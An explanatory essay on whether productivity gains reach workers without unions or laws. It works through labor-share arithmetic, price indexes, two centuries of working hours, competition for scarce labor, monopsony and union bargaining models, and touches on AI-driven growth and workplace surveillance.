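# Whether Productivity Gains Reach Workers Without Unions, Laws or Other Bargaining Power, Historically and Under AI

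## What it means for productivity gains to reach workers

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work with better machines, learn more or organize their work better, and the growth in material living standards since 1800 depends on it. Who gets the extra output is a separate matter. Workers can gain through higher pay or shorter hours for the same pay. Customers can gain when competition pushes prices down, or the owners of the business can keep the gains as profit.

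Economists and historians disagree about why workers shared in the very large productivity gains of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Some credit economic growth and employers' competition for scarce labor, while others credit trade unions and laws on wages and hours. If the first explanation is right, workers without unions or legal protection would do well in an artificial intelligence (AI) boom, but if the second is right, they could easily miss out on the gains.

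### The arithmetic of shares

The real wage is pay adjusted for changes in the prices of what workers buy. The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers. Pass-through is the part of a productivity gain that workers receive as higher pay.

Suppose a worker produces $100 of output an hour and is paid $60. The labor share, which is hourly pay divided by hourly output, is 60 percent. Its percentage change is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth. If both grow 2 percent a year, the share stays at 60 percent. If productivity grows 2 percent a year and wages grow 1 percent, then after 30 years the worker produces $181 an hour and is paid $81, and the share has fallen to about 45 percent.

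The worker in this example is a third better off than before, but the owners' part of each hour's output has risen from $40 to $100. The worker received $21 of the $81 in new output. Pass-through over the same thirty years is therefore a half when measured by growth rates (1 percent against 2) and about a quarter when measured in dollars, so an estimate of pass-through means little unless we know which measure it uses.

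Hourly pay and the labor share also reflect gains that workers take as free time, as long as weekly pay does not fall. A worker who goes from 40 hours a week to 32 on the same weekly pay gets a 25 percent rise in hourly pay. If weekly pay falls in proportion to hours, the worker has traded income for free time and has received no productivity gain.

The U.S. labor share averaged 64.3 percent from 1947 to 2000, according to *The compensation-productivity gap* (Fleck, Glaser and Sprague, 2011). The latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Bureau revises the series from time to time, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the drop is far larger than a revision would explain.

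### Whose prices

The example above ignored inflation, which is where much of the argument about American pay goes wrong. Real wages are dollar wages divided by a price index, and there are two reasonable indexes to choose from. An employer deciding whether a worker is worth the wage compares it with the price of what the firm sells, while the worker compares it with the price of household purchases such as food and rent. When those prices change at different rates, the same wage can look like a large raise to one and a cut to the other.

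Computer manufacturing is the extreme case. In a study of 183 American industries from 1987 to 2015, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that productivity in making computers and related equipment rose 16.0 percent a year. Hourly pay in the industry fell 3.4 percent a year measured against consumer prices, but rose 14.0 percent a year measured against the price of computers. Workers lost little, if any, of their share of the proceeds. Most of the gain went to the people and firms that bought computers, because prices fell so sharply.

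In that case the gain reached workers as cheaper goods, including workers in other industries. Pay also rose in industries where productivity hardly grew. American hospitals raised productivity 0.5 percent a year over the same period, while their hourly pay rose 1.5 percent a year after adjusting for consumer prices. Judging pass-through one industry at a time is therefore risky, because some of the gain reaches people who work elsewhere, through higher pay and cheaper purchases.

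For the economy as a whole, the gap between the growth of real hourly pay and the growth of productivity has exactly two parts: the change in the labor share, and the difference between output-price inflation and consumer-price inflation. Fleck and colleagues call this relationship "definitional rather than causal". It holds by construction, whatever the reason for the gap. The split in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* covers American business outside farming, in percentage points a year (the published parts add up to the published gap only to within 0.03 points):

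| Period | Real hourly pay growth minus productivity growth | Part from the labor share | Part from the price indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 1973–1990 | −0.63 | −0.09 | −0.57 |
| 1990–2000 | −0.68 | +0.08 | −0.77 |
| 2000–2015 | −1.13 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

Until 2000, the gap between average American pay and productivity came almost entirely from differences between the price indexes used to adjust each for inflation, and the labor share rose slightly in the 1990s. For average pay, at least, these figures give little support to the common claim that the gap opened in the 1970s because employers stopped sharing productivity gains. After 2000, the falling labor share accounts for more than half of the gap.

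Economists still dispute which index to use. Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote on his blog that the output price is the right one for testing basic theory, as CFO magazine reported. Jared Bernstein and Lawrence Mishel, then at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies the pay of ordinary workers, preferred consumer prices because households do not buy machine tools. Output prices are the right measure for asking whether employers keep a larger share, and consumer prices for asking whether workers live better. Fleck and colleagues attribute part of the divergence between the two indexes to computers, which make up more of what businesses produce than of what households buy. Much of the benefit of cheaper computers therefore went to firms equipping their offices. In other countries trade matters as well. The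 OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, notes that consumer prices include imports while the price of domestic output does not, so more expensive imports can lower real wages without changing how employers and workers divide what they produce.

These figures are all averages, so they include chief executives' pay. The Economic Policy Institute tracks the median worker, with half the workforce earning more and half earning less, and adds growing pay inequality among workers as a third part of the split. Most people's pay can therefore stagnate even when the labor share is constant, if the highest earners receive the increase.

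### Two centuries of output and hours

*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of what people have done with higher productivity, with series for 57 countries and regions that cover the whole world from 1800 to 2025. People in work averaged about 3,200 hours a year in 1800, or 60 to 65 hours a week with no holidays, and about 2,100 in 2025. Over the same period, output per hour, net of wear on buildings and machines, rose from about 0.7 euros to 16 euros at 2025 prices.

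The modern figure is solid. The IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), drawing on surveys from 160 countries, puts the average at 43 hours a week, or about 2,100 hours a year at 49 weeks. The early figure is much less certain, because the hours before 1960 come mostly from surveys of manufacturing, and in 1800 about two thirds of the world's workers were in agriculture. Andreescu and colleagues checked that hours inside and outside manufacturing followed consistent trends, but only for the years after 1960.

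They conclude that people used 35–40 percent of the productivity gain to work less and the rest to produce more. A short calculation gives the same range. Had people still worked 3,200 hours in 2025, at 16 euros an hour, each worker would have produced 51,200 euros, about 49,000 more than the 2,240 produced in 1800. Instead they worked 1,100 fewer hours, worth 17,600 euros at the 2025 rate, or 36 percent of that gain. The same calculation for everyone of working age, employed or not, whose hours fell from 2,100 to 1,300, gives 40 percent.

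The paper derives its "35–40 percent" fall in hours differently, from a statistical estimate of how hours move with productivity. It uses an elasticity of about −0.15, meaning that hours fall 0.15 percent when productivity rises 1 percent. A 24-fold rise in productivity then multiplies hours by 24 to the power −0.15, or 0.62, which is a fall of 38 percent. When the paper calculates the fall directly from output and productivity, it gets 33 percent.

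The percentage fall in hours is close to the share of the productivity gain taken as shorter hours only because output in 1800 was so small next to output in 2025. Over shorter periods, the two can differ widely. If productivity rises 10 percent and hours fall 5 percent, people have given up more than half of the extra output they could have had, yet the paper's method would put the share at 5 percent. The "35–40 percent" figure may therefore mislead if applied to a decade of AI-driven growth.

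Calculated with logarithms, the share of productivity gains taken as shorter hours over the full two centuries is much smaller, about 13 percent. Productivity rose about 23-fold, combining a 15-fold rise in output per worker with a 1.5-fold saving in hours. In yearly terms, productivity grew 1.4 percent, of which 1.2 percentage points went to extra output and 0.2 to shorter hours. The euro calculation gives a higher share because it values every hour given up since 1800 at 16 euros, including hours given up when an hour's work produced one or two. The logarithmic calculation compares each reduction with productivity at the time.

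The euro version shows how much more the world would produce if people still worked as much as they did in 1800 (about half as much again). The elasticity is a better guide to what a future gain might do to hours. At this elasticity, a doubling of productivity would cut a 40-hour week to about 36 hours. WID.world's summary of the paper, *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025), opens with John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that people would work 15 hours a week by 2030. To get from 40 hours to 15 at the same elasticity, productivity would have to rise nearly 700-fold.

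The series does not measure pay. It counts peasants, the self-employed, unpaid family workers and slaves along with wage earners, and about a third of all the hours in it were unpaid in 1800. It shows how the world divided its productivity gains between more output and more free time. The labor share measures how workers and owners then divided the output.

### Four causes and two views

Four things could have raised workers' pay or shortened their hours as productivity grew. Technology made an hour of work more valuable. Tight labor markets, in which employers compete for scarce workers, forced firms to pay for that value. Unions bargained for higher pay and shorter workdays, and laws set minimum wages and maximum hours.

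The first view attributes workers' gains to technology and tight labor markets together. A more productive worker is worth more to every employer, so a firm that holds pay down loses staff to its rivals. Workers' bargaining power comes from what they could get by leaving, known as their outside option. As people grow richer, they take part of the gain as free time, which economists call the income effect. Unions and laws matter less in this view, and may mostly formalize gains the market was already producing.

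The second view groups unions with legislation. On this view, workers often cannot leave easily, so employers can pay them less than they add to output (monopsony). Higher productivity then enriches owners until someone makes them share the gains. *American Capitalism* (1952), by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, is the classic statement of this view (its central chapter is reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, 2001). Textbook theory relied on competition between employers to protect workers. Galbraith thought that in an economy of a few giant firms, organized customers, suppliers and workers provided the effective restraint, which he called countervailing power.

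Galbraith's leading example was steel. A customer who thought a mill charged too much could go to another mill or do without steel, but a worker usually could not move and needed a job. In the early 1920s the industry still had a twelve-hour day and a 72-hour week. Galbraith argued that the companies' power led to the steelworkers' union, because it gave workers a reason to organize and created profits they could seek a share of. He pointed out that American farming, with its many small employers, had no significant union. Decades later, he admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

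Andreescu and colleagues side with the second view. They call their figure a "political" elasticity because most of the fall in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were gaining strength, and because hours fell further in Europe than in the United States. Hours in European manufacturing rose in the decades before 1860, when factory workers had little organization.

The timing is suggestive, but it fits the first view better than Andreescu and colleagues allow. They estimate that world productivity grew 0.9 percent a year from 1800 to 1910 and 2.2 percent from 1950 to 1990, so hours would have fallen faster in the later period even if workers' taste for leisure had not changed. The years since 1980 are harder to explain this way, because productivity has kept growing at close to 2 percent a year but hours have responded about half as strongly as over the full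 two centuries. Andreescu and colleagues link the weaker response to the decline of unions, though they grant that people who already have weekends and paid holidays may want extra time off less than people who worked 60 hours a week did.

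## The case that growth and scarce labor share the gains

Economists who credit growth and scarce labor argue that employers share productivity gains because they compete for the same workers, even though each would keep the whole gain if it could. Adam Smith made this argument in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. He thought employers usually have the upper hand in a dispute because they can hold out longer, and that they tend to keep wages down by unspoken agreement. But when demand for labor keeps growing, he argued, workers become scarce and employers break that agreement by bidding against one another.

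### Bidding for workers

If one more baker would add 20 loaves an hour to a bakery's output, and each loaf brings in $1.50 after flour and fuel, that baker is worth $30 an hour to the bakery. If bakers earn $24, the bakery makes $6 an hour by hiring one, and so does every other bakery in town. Because bakers are scarce, the bakeries outbid each other until the wage reaches the value of what the last baker hired adds to output, which economists call the value of the marginal product of labor.

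Now suppose every bakery gets ovens that double what a baker can produce. If bread still sold at the old price, another baker would bring in $60 an hour, well above the old wage, so bakeries would bid wages up again without any baker asking for a raise. In practice, bread would get cheaper and people from other trades would retrain as bakers, so much of the gain would go to people who buy bread, just as much of the gain from making computers more efficiently went to people who bought them.

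When productivity rises across many industries at once, pay rises even in industries where productivity has hardly changed. That would explain why pay in American hospitals rose faster than their productivity. A hospital that raised pay no faster than its own productivity would have lost staff to employers who could pay more.

The argument depends on there being many employers who don't collude, none large enough to hold wages down by hiring less. Workers must know what other firms pay and be able to move without losing much. A nurse with a mortgage in a town with one hospital does not meet these conditions. Firms must also want more workers than they can easily find, because they don't compete for workers when they have plenty of applicants.

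Another condition is that what one more worker adds, the marginal product, grows as fast as average output per worker. Competition ties pay to the marginal product, while labor productivity is the average. In the most common textbook model, the marginal product is a fixed fraction of the average, so pay and productivity grow at the same rate and the labor share never changes. That was a reasonable approximation for the United States between 1947 and 2000, when the labor share changed little. But a machine could raise a plant's total output while reducing what an extra worker adds, and pay would then fall as productivity rose, however hard employers competed.

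### The next-best job

Real labor markets are slower than the one in the bakery example. Firms take weeks to fill a job and workers take weeks to find one, so both lose something when they part. Economists who study these frictions treat the wage as a way of dividing what the two sides would lose by parting. Suppose a worker adds $40 an hour and could expect $24 elsewhere, allowing for the time spent looking. Any wage between $24 and $40 leaves both sides better off than separating. If they split the difference, the wage is $32.

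If the worker's productivity doubles to $80 and nothing changes at other firms, the same split gives a wage of $52, a rise of 63 percent. If productivity and outside offers double everywhere, the wage doubles to $64. If the worker's productivity stays at $40 but other employers raise their offers from $24 to $30, the wage rises to $35. So workers should get a larger share of a general rise in productivity than of a gain at one firm, and growth elsewhere can raise their wages.

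Growth improves workers' outside options by creating vacancies. A firm advertises a job when the profit it expects from filling it covers the cost of finding and training someone. Higher output per worker raises that profit, so firms advertise more jobs, job seekers find work sooner, and a threat to leave becomes believable. Many workers quit. Each time, the employer loses some output and has to find a replacement, so a firm that is losing people has a reason to pay more to those who stay. Other workers take a rival's offer to their boss, who matches it or loses them. A raise at one firm then improves the outside options of workers at other firms, so gains can spread even when workers are not organized.

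The same pressure applies to hours. Economic historian Robert Whaples explains that an employer who sets the workweek too long will lose staff and find few replacements at the usual wage. Workers in effect choose among jobs with different mixes of pay and free time.

Steel may be an example of scarce labor helping workers without a union, though Galbraith used the industry to show why they needed one. Blast furnace crews generally worked 84 hours a week when a big strike over hours failed in 1919. Four years later, U.S. Steel cut its twelve-hour day to eight. President Harding had put heavy pressure on the company, but new immigration restrictions had also reduced the supply of men willing to work such hours, which Whaples thinks may explain the timing.

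All of this depends on labor being scarce. If jobs become hard to find and the outside option in the example drops to $16, the worker earns $28 while producing as much as before. The best modern test of this mechanism is the American labor market after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff and few workers belonged to unions.

### Gains that arrive as lower prices

Firms compete for customers as well as workers. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can earn extra profit until rivals copy it and the price falls. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American nonfarm business kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit to society from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

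The figure is so low because innovators capture little of the benefit at first and soon lose most of that. Nordhaus estimated that they initially keep about 7 percent, and judged that this profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year. An invention worth $100 a year to society would then bring its owner $7 in the first year and less than $1 in the tenth, and the public would get the rest.

Nordhaus's finding is a strong argument for the growth view because most workers' households gain from cheaper goods whether or not anyone bargains for them. It is weaker evidence on how workers and owners divide income. He counted only the extra profit from innovation, above the ordinary return on capital, so owners' total share could grow even while innovators kept almost none of the gains as extra profit. The consumers he counts include shareholders, and households that spend more gain more from lower prices.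 His data also end in 2001, just as the American labor share was starting its long fall.

### Why a raise can shorten the week

A worker on $20 an hour who works 50 hours earns $1,000 a week. At $25 an hour, earning $1,000 takes 40 hours. Each hour off now costs $25 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But the worker is also richer and may want more free time (the income effect). A worker who chooses 46 hours works less and earns 15 percent more. Which effect is stronger cannot be determined from theory alone.

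H. Gregg Lewis, a labor economist at the University of Chicago, used these two effects in 1957 to explain why the American workweek had shrunk. *Whose Preferences Are Revealed in Hours of Work?* (Pencavel, 2015) reconstructs his argument. Lewis reasoned that a firm cares mostly about the total hours its staff work and little about how they divide them. Ten people working 60 hours and twelve working 50 both supply 600. Each worker can therefore choose a workweek at the going wage. Economic growth kept raising that wage, while people's taste for leisure stayed much the same. The record of wages and hours must then show how long workers wanted to work at each wage. Since hours fell as wages rose, the income effect must have been the stronger of the two. In the long run, Lewis wrote, "employers' preferences have played only a minor role".

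Pencavel found that in American manufacturing from 1890 to 1930, a 1 percent rise in real hourly pay went with a fall of about 0.27 percent in hours. At that rate, a 60-hour week would fall to about 50 hours when pay doubled. Lewis thought that heavy unemployment, or laws that actually limited hours, would disturb the relationship, so Pencavel leaves out the 1930s and the Second World War.

The weak point is the claim that firms do not care how long each person works, which requires the sixtieth hour of the week to be as productive as the thirtieth. Pencavel cites estimates for 20 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1994, and in 16 of them output rose significantly less than in proportion to hours per worker. Employers may also want a longer week because hiring and training a person costs the same whether that person works 30 hours or 60. Lewis recognized this in a 1969 paper that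 gave employers a say in the length of the week. If they have a say, the record of wages and hours reflects both what workers wanted and what suited their employers. Most economists who study hours kept using the 1957 version, and Pencavel therefore doubts the value of many of their results.

A more direct test of the income effect is whether people with income from sources other than work choose shorter hours, other things equal. Marvin Kosters looked for this effect in his 1966 doctoral thesis at Chicago, using 1960 census records on married men aged 50 to 64. Men on higher wages worked slightly less. But non-work income very often went with longer hours, and Kosters reported only the regressions in which it did not. This was poor support for the idea that people work less because they are richer.

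Workers at the cereal maker Kellogg's had unusual choice over their hours, according to Whaples. The company introduced a six-hour day in the Depression, and in 1946, 87 percent of the women and 71 percent of the men voted to return to it after the war. By 1957 most departments had switched to eight hours, and the last one followed in 1985. Workers explained that they wanted the extra money for consumer goods. Management also had a reason to press for longer shifts, because the cost of benefits such as health insurance did not depend on hours. Workers' preferences mattered, as Lewis said they would, but those preferences shifted toward a longer day during a long period of rising American pay.

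### A model of steadily falling hours

*Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell 2020) finds that hours worked fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year across countries. In the 25 countries covered by the 2016 working paper (Boppart and Krusell 2016), yearly hours per person fell steadily between 1870 and 1998, by about 0.46 percent a year. Economists' standard growth models had assumed that hours stay constant in the long run, largely because they did in the postwar United States.

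Boppart and Krusell's key formula links hours worked to productivity. If output per hour, and with it hourly pay, grows by a factor of γ each year (1.02 for 2 percent growth), hours change by a factor of γ^(−ν) and consumption by a factor of γ^(1−ν). The number ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. At ν = 0 the two cancel and hours never change. With rough averages of 2 percent yearly productivity growth and a 0.4 percent yearly fall in hours, 0.996 = 1.02^(−ν), so ν is about 0.2.

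Suppose productivity grows 2 percent a year for 35 years, so that hourly pay doubles. If the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly pay is −0.2, a 40-hour week shrinks to 40 × 2^(−0.2), or about 34.8 hours. The worker gains more than five hours of free time a week, and weekly pay still rises 74 percent (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The worldwide elasticity from Andreescu and colleagues gives a slightly longer week, about 36 hours.

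The formula assumes that an hour at work becomes harder to bear as people consume more. With ν at 0.2, people choose their hours so that hours multiplied by the fourth root of consumption stays the same from year to year. Boppart and Krusell prove that only preferences of this general kind produce hours that fall at a constant rate while consumption grows at a constant rate.

Some evidence beyond the long-run trend also supports the model. Estimates from American household data by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante (2014) imply a ν of 0.18, close to the 0.2 that Boppart and Krusell derived from national averages. Boppart and Krusell also compared 21 countries from 1955 to 2010 and found that hours generally grew more slowly, or fell faster, where productivity grew faster, with South Korea as the exception. Cette, Drapala and Lopez, in *The circular relationship between productivity and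 hours worked*, studied 21 countries from 1890 to 2019 and similarly found that a 1 percent rise in productivity reduced hours by 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the long run.

Cette and colleagues find that shorter hours themselves raise productivity, probably because people are less tired. A 10 percent cut in hours raised output per hour by roughly 4 to 6 percent, so part of the historical link between the two comes from the effect of hours on productivity. They also find that over short periods the income effect did not clearly dominate, and in some countries and decades hours rose with productivity. Even a correct long-run model may therefore not predict the first years of a boom well. They calculate that if digital technology revived productivity growth to the American pace of 1900 to 1975, the workweek would fall to 25 hours by the end of this century.

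The postwar United States fits this account poorly, since productivity grew strongly while hours per adult showed no lasting decline. Boppart and Krusell point out that hours per worker kept falling, and that hours per adult held up because many more women took paid jobs. They also suggest that stagnant pay for the typical worker may have played a part. In their model, hours fall as wages rise, so people whose pay has not risen have no reason to cut back.

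Taxes might explain why hours fell so much further in Western Europe, though Andreescu and colleagues attribute the difference to unions. The American economists Edward Prescott and Richard Rogerson argue that rising tax rates reduced what Europeans could keep from an extra hour of work.

### How much a good fit proves

Vandenbroucke (2009), in *Trends in hours*, estimates how much of the fall in the American workweek economic growth can explain. He built a model economy, set it to match the United States in 1900, and simulated how improving technology would change hours by 1950. In the model, wages rise, recreation gets cheaper, and the spread of wages between high and low earners changes. The model reproduces 82 percent of the actual fall in hours. Cheaper leisure goods account for only 7 percent of the fall, so higher wages explain most of it. The model also reproduces most of the narrowing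 in hours between high-paid and low-paid workers, which is a harder test than matching one average.

The 82 percent measures how far wages and prices could have reduced hours if workers had the tastes Vandenbroucke assumed and could act on them. Unions and laws may have caused more than the other 18 percent. Between 1900 and 1950 American wages rose, but so did union membership, and Congress passed a national overtime law in 1938. Any of these could have shortened the workweek along a similar path, and a model that includes only one set of causes will attribute the decline to that set. The period also includes the Depression and the Second World War, which Lewis would have excluded.

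Boppart and Krusell's model has a similar limitation, since they choose ν to match the fall in hours that they want to explain. They argue explicitly that, over a long enough period, laws and customs must respond to what people want. An eight-hour law would then be one way for a richer population to get the shorter day it already preferred.

That may be right, but it is an assumption of the model. The income effect explains why better-paid workers would want shorter hours. Someone who credits unions can accept that and still doubt that a worker alone could get them, because a factory runs its shifts for everyone at once. Proponents of the growth view answer that workers who dislike their hours will move to a firm with better ones, so the argument again depends on outside options and how easily people can move. Most of the economic historians whom Whaples surveyed accept growth and higher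 wages as the main reason the American manufacturing workweek shortened before the Depression.

To separate the two views, economists need places and periods in which wages and unionization did not rise and fall together. If growth and scarce labor caused working hours to fall, hours should have fallen wherever real wages rose, in nonunion trades as well as union ones, and about as fast in states without hours laws as in states with them. Much of the fall should have come before the laws later credited with it. Where wages did not rise, an hours law should have left many workers looking for overtime or a second job, because they would have wanted the money more than the time.

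## The case that workers need unions or laws

Economists and historians who attribute improvements in pay and hours to unions and laws doubt that employers will share productivity gains just because they fear losing workers to rivals. They argue that quitting usually hurts the worker more than the employer, and that new machines can make workers easier to do without. In their view, growth may make higher pay and shorter weeks affordable, but workers get them only when they can make it expensive for the employer to refuse or when the law requires it.

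### Two conditions for sharing the gains

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue that workers benefit from new machines only when the machines increase what an extra worker adds to output and workers have enough power to claim part of the increase.

Suppose 100 people in a warehouse pack 1,000 boxes an hour, and the owner buys machines with which 20 people can pack 2,000. Output per worker rises from 10 boxes to 100. But a twenty-first worker would have almost nothing to do, so the owner has no reason to compete for one, and 80 people need new jobs. Cheaper packing might bring in so many orders that the warehouse, or the firms it deals with, start hiring again. British weavers gained in this way when machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, until power looms took over weaving too. Technology can also create new kinds of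 work, such as the design, maintenance and clerical jobs that came with later industry. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks, because they raise labor's share of income, while automation tends to lower it even when wages rise.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce demand for labor. Two years later he took this back in a chapter added to the third edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined an employer who pays £13,000 a year in wages and makes £2,000 in profit. One year the employer sets half the workforce to building a machine, so the other half produces only £7,500 worth of goods. After taking the usual £2,000 profit, the employer has £5,500 left for the next year's wages, which is enough for fewer than half the workers.

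Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of Britain's handloom weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. But in his example, workers lose because the employer has less to spend on wages, not because they lack bargaining power. He expected savings from higher profits to restore demand for labor eventually. Many economists who credit growth for workers' gains would agree with his argument.

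The two sides disagree about whether workers need bargaining power to share in productivity gains. Acemoglu and Johnson draw the idea that they do from E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*. Thompson argued that when work moved from homes into factories, employers gained control over when and how hard people worked, while the government stopped workers from organizing to resist.

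This kind of control can lower pay even if output stays the same. When employers can't watch everyone, they pay a premium so that workers have too much to lose by slacking. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) uses a version of this idea in which the premium over what the worker could get elsewhere equals the cost of effort to the worker divided by the chance that the employer catches someone slacking. If effort costs the worker $4 an hour and the employer catches half of the slackers, the premium is $8. If cameras or software catch all of them, it falls to $4. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that employers will use AI for surveillance, and that workers will then get less of what AI adds to output.

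Their historical evidence that workers need power to share in growth is weaker than their evidence that machines can reduce demand for labor. Voting rights, trade unions and technology that created new tasks all spread in Britain after about 1850, when workers were also starting to share more widely in growth. The timing alone can't show that workers would have missed out without unions and votes. Economic theory offers more specific reasons to expect that they would have.

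### What an employer can hold back

Monopsony is a firm's power to pay workers less than they add to output. Economists measure it by e, the percentage of its workers a firm loses, roughly, when it cuts pay by 1 percent. If e is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workers. In the growth view's ideal labor market, e is infinite, because a firm that pays slightly too little loses all its workers.

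Take a firm with 100 workers on $20 an hour, and let e be 4. To attract one more worker, which is 1 percent more, the firm must raise pay by a quarter of a percent, or 5 cents. It has to pay the 5 cents to all 100 existing workers as well, which comes to $5 an hour. The new worker therefore costs about $25, and the firm hires only people who add at least that much. The general formula is:

wage = e / (1 + e) × the value of the worker's added output

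The worker earns 4/5, or 80 percent, of what he or she adds when e is 4, and 67 percent when e is 2.

Caldwell and colleagues report that most estimates of e fall between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. In one of the cleanest experiments, Mexico's federal government varied the pay it offered recruits, and the implied e was 2.15. Employers can have this power even where there are many of them, because workers know about only some of the jobs they could do and care about commutes, schedules and colleagues as well as pay. Breaking up large employers would therefore solve only part of the problem. The Roosevelt Institute's *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* (2020) describes firms that put up with constant turnover because low pay saves them more than the turnover costs.

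The formula probably exaggerates how much employers hold back. Workers take time to change jobs, so e is larger over several years than over a few months, and many of the studies cover short periods. Caldwell and colleagues calculate that an e of 3 could imply a labor share as low as 47 percent, well below their figure for the actual share. Something must be holding pay above what the formula predicts, possibly including ideas of fairness, the need to motivate staff, minimum wages and unions. Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, compared 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and also suspect that labor market institutions limit much of employers' power.

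Some employers seem to have power to lower wages that they don't use. Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire found that when companies brought in managers with business degrees, wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, but productivity did not change.

Under monopsony, pay falls behind productivity when e, the elasticity of labor supply to the employer, falls. If e stays at 4, pay stays at 80 percent of what a worker adds to output, so when added output doubles, pay does too. But if new machines raise what a worker adds from $25 an hour to $30 and also make other jobs harder to find, e might drop from 4 to 2. Pay would then go from 80 percent of $25 to two thirds of $30, both of which are $20. Something similar happens in recessions, when workers quit less and respond less to differences in pay.

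### Bargaining over pay and hours

Many employers negotiate pay instead of simply announcing it. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the result in 1950. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The predicted agreement is the one that makes this product as large as possible:

(worker's gain over fallback)^b × (employer's gain over fallback)^(1−b)

The worker's power weight, b, is a number between 0 and 1. When both sides count their gains in dollars, each gets its fallback plus a share of what is left, b for the worker and 1−b for the employer.

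*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows how bargaining weights can come from differences in patience. If two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay, the more patient side gets more. A worker who is three times as impatient as the employer, perhaps because the rent is due, gets a quarter of the gain.

*Hours and wages* (Del Rey, Naval and Silva, 2022) applies Nash's bargaining method to pay and hours together. Both sides want the workweek that leaves the most to divide, so they lengthen it until the burden of another hour on the worker would outweigh the output it adds. They then set pay to divide the total.

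Suppose a worker produces $1,600 in a 40-hour week. The fortieth hour adds $20 of output and costs the worker $20 in effort and lost free time. Each further hour adds $1 less than the one before, as the worker tires, and costs the worker 50 cents more. Forty hours is therefore the best week for the worker and employer combined. Over the whole week, the worker's effort and lost free time cost $400.

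Now let b be one half. A worker who walks out alone has $200 a week to live on. The employer can find a replacement at the same pay, but recruiting and training cost the equivalent of $200 a week, so the employer's fallback is $600. The two fallbacks and the $400 cost of effort add up to $1,200, which leaves $400 of the $1,600 to split. The worker gets half of that, plus the $200 fallback and the $400 for effort, for a total of $800 a week, or $20 an hour.

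If everyone strikes and the employer can't replace them, sales stop and the employer's fallback drops to zero. The strikers still have $200 each, now from a strike fund. There is $1,000 left to divide, and pay comes to $1,100. The power weight hasn't changed. Then suppose better machines add $400 a week to each worker's output, without changing the best length of the week:

| | Weekly pay when output is $1,600 | Weekly pay when output is $2,000 |
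|---|---|---|
| Worker bargaining alone | $800 | $800 |
| All workers striking together | $1,100 | $1,300 |

The worker bargaining alone gets none of the gain, because a replacement would be just as productive with the new machines, so the employer's fallback rises by the full $400. The union gets half of the gain. In this example, jobs in the town are scarce, so the worker's fallback doesn't rise when other firms buy the machines.

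A better job elsewhere may matter less in a negotiation than the growth view supposes. In Binmore and colleagues' model, the option of leaving has no effect unless it beats what the worker would get by continuing to bargain. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that a job seeker can credibly threaten only to hold out for more, because going back to searching would be worse. In a strike, each side's bargaining power depends on how it gets by while the strike lasts. Cramton and Tracy point out in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that strikers who find temporary work can fall back on that wage, while the others depend on public benefits or strike pay.

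Employers can also prepare for strikes. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* gives the examples of stockpiling 30 days of goods and agreeing with competitors to help each other through strikes. In its example, the union would settle for $900 instead of $1,100 if stockpiled goods brought in $400 a week per striker. Employers can also hire strikebreakers, which is harder when few people are out of work. *Capitalist-Worker Conflict and Involuntary Unemployment* (Osborne 1984) describes an employer who deliberately leaves some people unemployed so that replacements will be available. Scarce labor and unions therefore strengthen each other, which makes it harder to tell from history which of them raised pay.

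In the example, the week is 40 hours whatever the balance of power. But power can shorten the week if it makes workers richer and they come to value time off more (the income effect). If an hour off became worth a fifth more to them, the best week for both sides would shrink to 37.5 hours. Power also matters when the employer sets the schedule alone. At $16 an hour, the employer would choose a 44-hour week, because the forty-fourth hour still adds $16, while the worker would prefer 32. A union that negotiates hours as well as pay could get the week down to 40. *Hours of Work and Trade Unionism* (Earle and Pencavel, 1990) is consistent with this, finding that stronger unions went with shorter full-time hours between 1920 and 1980.

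### Workers who never join

Unions can raise pay for people who don't belong to them. Suppose a nonunion employer thinks there is a one in three chance that its workers will organize, and that a union would win them $3 an hour more. On average the threat costs the employer $1 an hour per worker, so it makes sense to give a raise of up to $1 if that would keep the union out. Economists call this the threat effect. It can also shorten the workweek, if workers would organize to get shorter hours. The raise disappears once the risk of organizing does, so nonunion workers should lose ground when unions decline.

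Pattern agreements spread gains more directly. A union settles with one leading company and then demands the same terms from its competitors, which are less likely to resist when their rivals face the same costs. Some countries go further and apply an agreement to a whole sector.

Caldwell and colleagues cite several studies in which the gains from such sector-wide deals spread further. When a single employer raises pay, the results are mixed. Mandated raises for nurses at American veterans' hospitals led nearby hospitals to pay more, but when large low-wage companies adopted their own minimum wages, other local employers did not follow.

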